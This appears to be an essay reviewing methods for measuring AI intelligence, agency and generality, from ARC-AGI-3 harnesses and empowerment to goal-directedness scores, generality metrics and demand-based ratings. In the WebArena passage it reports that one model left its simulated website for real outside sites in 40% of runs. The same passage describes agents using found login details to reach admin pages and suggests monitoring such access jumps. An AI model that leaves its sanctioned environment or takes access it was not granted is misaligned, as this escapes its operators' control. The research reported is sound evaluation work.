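They define intelligence as a *disposition* to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a fragile glass's tendency to break when dropped. They then ask which object has the disposition, using a simple circuit as an example. A battery, a wire and a socket together light any bulb that someone screws in. The battery only produces current, the wire only conducts it, and the socket only passes it on. If we remove any of the three, the bulb stays dark, so the ability to light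 it belongs to the whole circuit.

An agent's performance also usually changes with its context, so Barack and Jaegle conclude that the disposition to perform tasks belongs to the agent and context together. They infer from this that intelligence is tied to a context and specific to a task, and that no single scale can compare all agents.

The argument fits the harness experiments well. Playing a game takes both a model and a harness, and we cannot divide the score between them in a unique way because their shares depend on which we change first. At maximum effort, replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness added 54.9 points on the private games, and then switching Astra to the adapter added another 35.9. Suppose Sol would have gained 25 points from the adapter on the private games, as it did from similar settings on the public ones. If we changed the harness first, it would get credit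 for 25 of the same 90.8 points, and the new model would get credit for 65.8.

We can still learn about the model itself. Barack and Jaegle accept that each part of the circuit has dispositions of its own, and we can test a battery by connecting it to different circuits. Similarly, we can compare models in the same harness, then repeat the comparison in other harnesses. If one model does better in nearly all of them, its advantage does not depend on any one harness.

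Chollet would dispute their starting point, that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks, because he defines it as efficiency at learning tasks. But his definition has the same problem, since Astra also learned the games far more efficiently when it could keep its reasoning.

### What would a fair comparison with people allow?

ARC Prize aims to give people and machines the same procedure, so that neither has extra information or strategies. The human testers of ARC-AGI-3 could remember what they had been thinking on earlier moves, so by that principle a model should be able to keep its earlier reasoning too.

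The principle also counts against some aids that models get. The Standard harness lets a model carry written notes from one move to the next, but the human testers had no scratch pad. The harness therefore gives the model a kind of memory that the testers lacked, while removing one that they had. The testers could not run code either, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results with programming tools as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

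Time and money are harder to equalise. People had about 20 minutes for each game, with a firm limit of 30, and earned roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. Astra's run with the adapter at maximum effort cost about $315 per game ($17,332 for 55 games). A comparison limited to $13 per game might favour people, at least at current prices.

The choice of human standard also matters, because a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, far below that estimate, but was only about ten points below it with its normal memory.

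To compare people and models on equal terms, the Foundation could test two more groups of people on the same games, one with pen and paper and the other with programming tools. It could then compare the first group with models that keep notes and the second with models that write code.

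## Can agency be measured without a reward set by the tester?

Giving people and models the same tools makes their scores easier to compare, but the scores still measure progress towards a goal the tester chose. An agent that pursues a different goal, or cannot reach any goal in its current surroundings, scores zero. Some researchers therefore want to measure *agency*, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, separately from success.

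### Agents that fail

Suppose a chess program considers its possible moves and plays the one most likely to win. It could still lose every game for reasons that have little to do with how it chooses:

- A broken cable stops its moves from reaching the board.
- Its camera shows every piece except the opponent's queen.
- The game has rules that the program has no way to represent.
- The opponent works out what it is trying to do and keeps changing the rules to prevent it.

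The program runs the same calculation in all four cases. If agency required success, unplugging the cable would stop the program from being an agent, and plugging it back in would make it one again. Researchers who define agency purely by behaviour may accept this, but it means that agency depends on the cable as much as on the program.

A system can also succeed without agency. A ball in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever we release it, but few people would call it an agent. A good measure of agency should score the failing chess program higher than the ball.

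### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has, regardless of its goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options.

For an agent in state s, empowerment is:

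E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

Here A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows, and I is their *mutual information*, the number of bits that A tells us about S′. H(S′ | s) is our uncertainty about where the agent will end up, and H(S′ | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what it did. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing the actions. (The original version uses what the agent's sensors register instead of the state itself, so an agent that cannot detect its own effects has no empowerment.)

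For example, a robot in the middle of a large grid can move one square left, right, up or down, or stay put. There are 25 possible sequences of two actions, but many lead to the same square, so the robot can reach only 13 different squares. The result of each action is certain, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when the robot is equally likely to end up on each of the 13 squares, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner, the robot can reach only six squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

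Nobody had to choose a goal to calculate these numbers. Salge and colleagues say the same formula applies to very different kinds of control, such as money in a bank account or a chimpanzee's social status. They also discuss the hypothesis that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, but say the evidence is not yet conclusive.

However, empowerment has the same weakness as a task score when used to measure the agent. A robot that plans carefully and one that moves at random both have 3.70 bits in the open and 2.58 in the corner, so a favourable position raises the figure for any agent. A better body also raises it. If the robot could also move diagonally, it could reach 25 squares in two steps, giving it 4.64 bits. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment measures an agent's potential to change its future, not how it uses that potential.

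The chess program with the broken cable has zero empowerment, like the ball, because its actions have no effect. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death.

The result also depends on how the tester describes the world. If we record only which row the robot is in, two steps from the middle of the grid lead to five possible rows, and empowerment falls from 3.70 bits to 2.32. Zhou and colleagues object that control over externally defined states can lead an agent to specialise in the details of one description. They propose measuring an agent's control over its own knowledge instead. In the game Minecraft, for example, an agent that wants control over its surroundings might build a fortress suited to the local forest, which would be no use in a desert. An agent that wants control over its knowledge would learn building methods that it can adapt. But to calculate this,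 a tester would need to list what the agent knows and the ways it can change that knowledge, and nobody has such a list for a large language model.

### Estimates for language models

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, take account of how an agent chooses. Their measure, *effective empowerment*, is how much information the agent's actual choices carry about later states, rather than the maximum that any way of choosing could carry.

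The grid shows what difference this makes. In a simplified version of their measure, we ask how much a robot's first action tells us about where it will be after two steps:

| How the robot chooses | Uncertainty before we know its first action | Uncertainty afterwards | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the five actions at random each time | 3.54 bits | 2.32 bits | 1.22 bits |
| Picks one of four directions at random and keeps going | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
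| Always goes right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second robot scores highest because its first move shows where it is going. Effective empowerment is therefore higher for agents that keep going towards the goal they first headed for. But any agent whose behaviour we can already predict scores zero, even if it takes the best possible route to its only goal.

Song and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each agent many different goals, so that its actions vary. Their formula never uses the goals, but the testers' choice of goals still affects the result.

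Their method also has to handle different descriptions of the same state, such as "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", which a program that counts exact descriptions would treat as different states. Song and colleagues convert each description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then train neural networks to tell the states that really followed from states taken from other runs, once with the agent's action given and once without it. The difference between the two results estimates how much the action reveals about the states that follow. In two simple games where the true values are known, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. With reworded descriptions of a grid world, the typical error was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 for counting exact descriptions.

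When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The games had not changed, so the drop came from the change in the agents. They also compared effective empowerment with the maximum possible, and found that agents achieved less of that maximum as boxes were added to the grid or disks to the puzzle. This comparison is a good way to separate the agent's contribution from that of its position, but calculating the maximum is practical only in small environments.

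Results were more mixed when Song and colleagues tested four models on WebArena, a collection of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. Across all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39.

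One model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the tasks in the simulated version of Reddit but had fairly high effective empowerment. In 40% of its runs, it left for outside websites, including the real Reddit, where it could reach many more pages. This gave it real control but did not help with the tasks.

They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. On the airline tasks, effective empowerment was 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 from the smallest model to the largest, and the models' rewards followed the same order. But three models would match by chance one time in six, and their pass rates of 28% to 34% were lower than the 38% that Zhu and colleagues' agent got by giving empty responses. On the retail tasks, the order was reversed. The smaller models invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and the method counted this variety as control, which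 made weak agents look capable.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure of how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

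In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares. There is cheese on one of them, with equal chances of left and right, and the mouse can smell which. MacDermott and colleagues model a mouse that wants cheese with the formula:

π(a) ∝ exp(β · U(a))

U(a) is the expected value of moving in direction a, which is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. β determines how reliably the mouse chooses the better direction. If β is zero, it chooses at random. If β is negative, it tends to avoid the cheese. The goal-directedness score uses whichever β gives the best predictions:

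Score = max over β of the average of [log π(action) − log(1/number of actions)]

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. The formula gives these results for other mice:

| Mouse | Gets the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 |
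| Always goes towards the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes left, with the cheese always on the left | 100% | 0.69 |

The measure handles one kind of failure well. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese because something has reversed its sense of smell gets the same score as one that always finds it. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so the chess program with the broken cable scores zero for winning. A mouse would also score zero for getting cheese if someone always moved the cheese out of reach after the mouse chose a direction, because both directions would then have the same value.

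The last two rows of the table show that an environment can still make a null agent look goal-directed. For example, if the cheese never moves, we cannot tell whether a mouse wants the cheese or just always turns left.

An agent automatically gets less credit for reaching an easy goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and gradually enlarged the goal from one square to four. The best agent's score for reaching the goal fell as the goal grew, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. Burnell and colleagues' navigation test needed this kind of correction when its designers added 1,000 easy trials.

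The score stayed high when the researchers had a program search for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour instead of specifying one themselves. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the program could attribute a narrower, more difficult goal to it.

The measure works less well for the ball in the bowl. If we treat the direction the ball rolls as a choice, the goal of being as low as possible predicts its behaviour very well. The formula compares that prediction only with random choice, not with the laws of motion, which would predict the ball just as well. An earlier method by Orseau and colleagues compares the explanation that a system is an agent with the explanation that it is only a device, which seems a better way to exclude the ball.

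Choosing what to measure is also difficult. Any system whose choices are fully predictable gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

### Does a model use the abilities it has?

Suppose an agent fails because it lacks an ability. We could still ask whether it made full use of the abilities it did have. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness in this way:

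GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in a text-based world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a careful builder would measure each block several times.

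In a separate test, the researchers asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. To find out how well the model could do with errors of that size, they simulated an agent that made similar errors and always chose the two blocks with the highest estimates. Suppose randomly chosen pairs average 15 cm, the simulated agent averages 17 cm, and the model averages 16.5 cm. The model's GD is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still get 1 if it chooses blocks as well as its measurements allow.

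Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate block heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and the results did not rule out that they used them fully. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

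The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, but the model still performed well below its abilities.

These results depend on assumptions about why the models did worse on larger tasks. Everitt and colleagues checked that longer conversations did not explain the drop, and the records of the models' reasoning suggested that they nearly always understood how to approach the tasks. But in three of the four main tasks, the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that stopped measuring early could have been pursuing another goal effectively. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers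 left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies.

The method is useful for agents with limited abilities, but not for agents in environments where nothing they do can improve on a random result. In that case the fraction's numerator and denominator are both zero, so the agent has no score. The tester also has to set the goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that repeated failure may reflect limited ability instead of the absence of a goal. It finds that an agent's behaviour survives changes to the environment that leave the task equally difficult, but that the agent is also sensitive to irrelevant cues that look like goals. The researchers then looked for information about the goal in the network's internal activity, using small programs called *activation probes*. Unlike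 the behavioural measures, a probe might in principle find a goal in the disconnected chess program. But finding information about a goal in a network would not prove that the network uses that information to choose actions.

### Goals that the agent sets for itself

An *autotelic* agent sets its own goals. Salge and colleagues describe a principle that Luc Steels proposed in 2004, in which an agent tries to keep its learning challenging but not overwhelming. The designer no longer has to choose each goal, but still has to write the rule for what counts as challenging enough.

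Counting how many of its own goals an agent achieves is an unreliable measure of agency, because an agent that always set itself the goal of staying put would score 100%. Legg and Hutter placed the goal system outside the agent partly to avoid this problem. Weighting goals by difficulty would help, but the tester would then have to judge how difficult each goal was.

The tester also has to find out what the agent's goal is. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience by the agent's preference. The paper notes that the subjects of an experiment may not see the task as the experimenter does, or want what its reward implies they want. In its example, someone who only wants to get to the park can treat all routes as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass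 a café.

Suppose the direct route to the park takes 80 steps and the route past the café takes 120. A tester who assumed that the walker only wanted to reach the park, and used the formula from ARC-AGI-3, would score the longer route (80/120)², or 44%. But that route may be perfect for a walker who wanted to get coffee on the way.

A tester can look for an agent's own goal by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Assuming that people and machines always do what they want would not work, because every agent would then count as perfect at something. Suppose a walker takes a detour past a café. If the walker takes the direct route when the café is closed, coffee is a good explanation for the detour, but if the walker still goes past the café, the detour may have been a habit. Psychologists use a similar method when they make a reward less valuable and check whether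 an animal keeps working for it. These tests can provide evidence about a goal the tester did not choose, but only if the tester thinks of changing the right thing.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) set a stricter condition, that an agent's standards of success must come from the agent itself. They draw on *enactive* theories, which treat perception and thought as ways of actively engaging with the world. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so its actions can succeed or fail according to whether they meet its own needs. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether any given AI system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria come from the system itself.

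They answer no to both for large language models. Their first answer seems too strong for current agents. With the Schema harness, for example, models wrote programs to predict an unfamiliar game and checked the programs against what happened. The models needed feedback from the game, but animals also rely on feedback from the world. The second answer is easier to defend, because the testers told the models to win the game.

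If self-maintenance is the standard, we could measure how long a system keeps itself running. But the tester would then have chosen survival as the goal, and a sheltered environment would raise the score. For example, a server in a well-run data centre can last for years while people do all the maintenance.

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, doubts that machines act at all. He imagines an automated car factory that runs only after a person presses a button. Even if its robots improvise when a part is missing, he argues, they are executing a program and have not decided anything. He contrasts them with complex organisms, which can choose whether to respond to an input. The factory's purpose did come from people, but this does not settle whether the factory is an agent. Evolution gave people their basic drives, and we still call people agents.

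### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that we can only decide whether a system has agency relative to a *reference frame*, a choice of how to describe the system. It uses an established definition of agency that requires, among other things, a standard of success and the ability to adapt, but claims that its conclusion does not depend on the exact definition.

One of its examples is a thermostat. Whether the system chooses its own temperature depends on where we draw its boundary. If the system is only the device on the wall, someone else chooses the temperature. If it also includes the person who turns the dial, the system chooses the temperature and can change it later. The same question came up with harnesses. A model that doesn't retain its plans from one move to the next may be able to pursue a long-term goal once we count its memory software as part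 of the agent.

The other measures also depend on such choices. The robot's empowerment was 3.70 bits when we recorded its square and 2.32 bits when we recorded only its row, and a mouse's goal-directedness depends on whether we measure it with respect to cheese or movement. This does not make agency arbitrary, just as a train passenger's speed is not arbitrary because it depends on what we measure it against. Everyone who measures that speed relative to the track should get the same answer. A claim about an AI system's agency should therefore specify what counts as part of the system and which outcomes the tester recorded.

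A *graded profile* rates agency on several dimensions instead of giving a single yes-or-no answer. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses four: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the environment), goal complexity (how demanding a goal the agent can handle) and generality. Separate ratings are useful because an agent could have a great deal of power but only a very simple goal.

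A profile's value depends on the tests used to produce it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects tests for a similar list of five dimensions, and some of these tests are ordinary performance measures. For example, the *Tool Dexterity Index* (AlShikh and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −0.5 for ignoring a better tool and −1 for misuse, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that chose well six times out of ten, ignored a better tool twice and misused one twice would score 0.3. The tester has to decide which tool was best, and that depends on the goal.

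### What works on a deployed model today?

A deployed model is one that people already use, often through an online service that hides its internal activity. Some of the measures need far more access than others:

| Measure | What the tester needs | Can it be used now? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum empowerment | The effects of every available action | Only in small environments with known rules |
| Effective empowerment | Many records of what the agent observed and did | Yes, by anyone with the records |
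| Goal-directedness by prediction | Variables to measure, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment | In small simulated worlds |
| Use of existing abilities | Tasks that divide into parts with clear scores | Yes, through an online service |
| Activation probes | Access to the network's internal activity | Yes, by the developer, or by anyone if the model is public |
| Graded profile | Agreed levels and tests for each dimension | Yes, but it relies on judgment |

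Everitt and colleagues' test is the easiest for outsiders to run, but it measures only commitment to goals the tester provides. Calculating effective empowerment requires no goal, and on WebArena it added only about 5% to the cost of collecting the records. However, it measures how much control an agent has, not the goals the agent would use that control for.

Monitoring an agent's control can still be useful. Song and colleagues changed one of their simulated websites so that agents had to find a username and password to use its administration pages. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details had an average effective empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. (The negative value results from the approximation.) A company could use similar jumps to notice when an agent gains access to something important, without listing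 every such event in advance. It would still have to check whether the agent was authorised, because an intruder could produce the same jump.

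## How can generality be measured separately from average success?

An agent can have great control in one kind of environment and be helpless in all others. Testers usually measure how widely an agent can succeed by averaging its results over many tasks, but two very different systems can have the same average.

Suppose a test has tasks at every level of difficulty from 0 to 10, and two systems each complete 50% of them. The first is steady and completes every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. The second is patchy and completes half the tasks at every level. For example, it might complete every task written in words but none that involves a picture, however simple the picture.

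If we know how hard a new task is, we can predict whether the steady system will complete it, but not whether the patchy system will. The steady system has more *generality*, meaning that it succeeds about equally often on different kinds of task of similar difficulty.

### Success at each level of difficulty

When every result is a pass or a fail, measuring how much a system's results vary from task to task doesn't separate generality from average success, as Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*. If the system passes a share p of the tasks, the variance is always p(1 − p), so it gives no information beyond the average. The steady and patchy systems both have a variance of 0.25.

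Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, plot success against difficulty instead. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks that a system completes at difficulty h. Its *capability*, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They then calculate the *spread*, S, and define generality, Γ, as its reciprocal:

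M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

M is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. For a given capability, it is smallest when the system completes all the easiest tasks and nothing else. In that case 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero. The table adds a third system, which completes only the hardest half of the tasks:

| System | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
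| Steady: everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Patchy: half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Only the tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1. On that scale, the three systems get 1, 0 and −1.

If the curve falls smoothly, generality is roughly its steepness. Real curves often zigzag and have no single slope, so the formula uses the whole curve.

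Each level of difficulty counts once, however many tasks it contains, so Burnell and colleagues' 1,000 extra easy trials would not raise a system's capability. But under this formula, a system that fails everything has a spread of zero and therefore infinite generality, so generality means little unless testers report capability with it. A test without hard tasks can also make a system look more general than it is. If the tasks stopped at difficulty 4, any system that completed them all would have a spread of zero, however erratic it was on harder ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore recommend including tasks so easy that every system completes them and tasks so hard that every system fails.

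The formula also doesn't distinguish a specialist from a system that succeeds at random, since both could complete half the tasks at every level. Testers could separate them by repeating the tasks, because a specialist would fail the same ones each time.

### Letter puzzles, mazes and smells

In one comparison by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. These programs solved some difficult series of that type but failed simple series of other types.

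Several of the programs were null agents that always answered with the same letter. Most had low capability and low generality, but the one that always answered "a" looked more general than the rest, because "a" happened to be the answer to a few easy problems.

People are not always general either. When 496 people attempted 23 mazes, about 13% did relatively worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. They may have used strategies that suited only some mazes, such as staying near the middle. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. People did no better than a simple learning program in the test of small artificial environments mentioned earlier, and such programs were also more general than people there.

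Low generality can also cast doubt on a theory of how an ability works. Psychologists test rats' memory by having them pick out a new smell from among familiar ones. When ten rats had to remember up to 72 smells, their success declined only gradually as the number of smells grew. Their generality was low, so the number of smells was a poor guide to whether a rat would succeed. This casts doubt on the "span" that psychologists often report, which implies that a rat remembers every smell until its memory is full.

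These results depend on how the researchers measured difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took the answers of 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species and analysed the same answers using two definitions of a difficult flower. The first was the share of the ten flowers most similar to it that belong to other species. By that definition, a neural network was the most capable program, and more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32). The second was the number of questions a decision tree needs to identify the flower. By that definition, a simpler statistical method was the most capable program, and the correlation was 0.11.

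If a task has no obvious measure of difficulty, testers can use the share of systems that fail it. That share depends on which systems they include. For example, adding a thousand copies of a program that solves only a few obscure problems would make those problems look easy.

### Should generality replace intelligence?

While Goldfeder and colleagues reject generality as a goal, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want researchers to stop testing for intelligence and measure generality alone. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests:

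- **Generality:** AI systems should be able to do many tasks.
- **Stability:** a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence.
- **Realism:** intelligence is a real property that explains success.

They keep only the first. They argue against intelligence tests by showing that models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. The different rankings show that the two tests measure different things, but not that the puzzles fail to measure intelligence, since people may vote for an answer because it is friendly or well presented.

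Dhar and colleagues argue mainly from a thought experiment about engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares a robot for handball and badminton only, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence", but no such trait can meet the conflicting demands of the three sports. A third trains a robot on all three sports and succeeds. The example shows that we can aim for generality without believing in a single trait behind it. It is weak evidence that no such trait exists, because Dhar and colleagues assume that the sports conflict. The successful engineer also knew in advance that the robot would have to play polo.

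Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over all relevant tasks. They then point out that an average cannot distinguish a system that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest. To solve this, they use a spread formula that they trace to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, although it is different:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the system's successes. With this formula, the steady system and the system that completes only the tasks above difficulty 5 both have a spread of 3.2. The formula therefore cannot distinguish the kinds of system that Dhar and colleagues used to show why an average was not enough. A system that completed every task from 0 to 10 would have a spread of 9.1, so it would be rated less general than the patchy system, which has a spread of 6.5. The original formula has neither problem, and their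 proposal could use it instead.

They also prove that testing a model on n related tasks instead of one tightens the guarantee about its performance on further tasks by a factor of about √n. With 100 tasks, the margin of error would be about a tenth as large. This is a good reason to test widely, but the guarantee covers only new tasks from the same source, which someone still has to choose.

### The general factor

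Psychologists have studied general ability for over a century by comparing people with one another. Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He proposed that a single *general factor*, g, explained much of this pattern.

In the simplest version, a person's score on test i is:

scoreᵢ = λᵢ · g + sᵢ

The *loading*, λᵢ, is how strongly the test depends on g, and sᵢ is everything specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.56 with puzzles. The loading for vocabulary is then √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56), or 0.9. The loadings for arithmetic and puzzles are 0.8 and 0.7.

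A strong general factor doesn't show that any particular person is general. In the maze experiment, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the differences between people, yet some individuals had very high generality. Hernández-Orallo explains that the factor is a property of a group of people and a set of tests together. Spearman found an average correlation between tests of 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. This may be because the more able people differed less from one another, which left less for any factor to explain.

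### Factors across AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, with conflicting results. According to the ADeLe Team, who have developed a rival method, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić (2023) found one. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used a similar method and found two, which he called general capability and "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

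As we saw, larger training runs could raise a model's scores across benchmarks, and this could look like a general ability. Suppose two developers each build a small, a medium and a large model:

| Model | History score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, small | 20 | 30 |
| Developer B, small | 30 | 20 |
| Developer A, medium | 50 | 60 |
| Developer B, medium | 60 | 50 |
| Developer A, large | 80 | 90 |
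| Developer B, large | 90 | 80 |

History and arithmetic scores have a correlation of 0.92 across all six models, but this isn't strong evidence of a general factor. The common factor is size, which improves both skills separately. At each size, the model that is better at history is worse at arithmetic. A second factor would distinguish the two developers, much as Claudiness distinguishes one company's models from others. Shared training data could also produce a common factor. To test whether size or shared data explains a common factor, researchers would have to compare models of similar size trained on similar data.

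The ADeLe Team has two further objections to factor analysis of AI models. First, the population of models keeps changing. If every current model can read well, reading explains none of the differences between them and will not appear as a factor, even though every test depends on it. An ability that all the models lack will not appear either. Second, the tests are not diverse enough. Burnham, for example, used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. The team also considers it inconsistent to say both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are "jagged", or very uneven.

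A defender of factor analysis could argue that jaggedness is compatible with a single general factor, because factors describe how models differ from one another, and all the models might be uneven in the same way. If every model were much better at law than at reading clocks, one factor could still explain why some models do better than others at both. A study that finds one factor also need not contradict a study that finds three, because some theories of human intelligence place a general factor above several narrower ones. The changing population of models is a harder problem to answer, since developers release new models every few months.

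### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. If a model with capability C scores p on a benchmark with difficulty D, the formula is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a · (C − D)

The parameter *a* determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. The method can therefore compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. A high score on an easy benchmark counts for less than the same score on a hard one.

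Epoch gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every C and D would leave all the predictions unchanged. The scores therefore don't show that GPT-6 Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4.

The ADeLe Team objects that the scale depends on which models and benchmarks Epoch includes, so it can shift when either changes. The scale also has only one dimension. Two models with the same scores on every benchmark get the same capability estimate, even if one performs consistently within each benchmark and the other unevenly. The index is useful for tracking overall progress, but it does not measure generality.

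### Rating tasks by what they demand

ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, starts with a fixed list of abilities instead of deriving factors from scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published the method in *Nature* as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026). They rate each test item on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a demand as something a fully competent solver must meet to produce a correct answer.

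Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover kinds of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. For example, a story about someone who doesn't know that her marble has moved may rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with numbers.

The 2025 preprint of the study describes the next steps:

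1. The researchers ran 15 language models on 16,108 items, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
2. For each scale, they selected the items on which no other demand was higher than that one.
3. They plotted each model's success against the level of demand and fitted a curve.
4. They took the level at which the curve predicted 50% success as the model's ability.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the selected items correctly. If the researchers had repeated the hardest items 500 times, its average score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

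GPT-4o rated the 16,108 items on 18 scales because having people do it would have cost too much. On a sample that five people also rated, its agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

### How well the ratings predict success

To predict whether a model would succeed on a particular item, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They trained a separate program for each model. They compared these programs with a language model that they had trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions:

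| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

These figures show how often the program gives a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong, not the percentage of its predictions that were correct. Guessing would score 0.5. Using the model's average score as the prediction would also score 0.5, because it gives every item the same chance.

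The ratings therefore contain information that carries over to new tasks. Once the items had ratings, training the program for one model took four seconds, while training the language model took 300 hours.

The predictions are weaker evidence that models have 18 separate abilities. They come from a program trained on the ratings, not directly from the ability profiles, and Zhou and colleagues found that six dimensions predicted success almost as well as all 18. Some demands also usually rise together. Abstraction, for example, correlated above 0.8 with two others.

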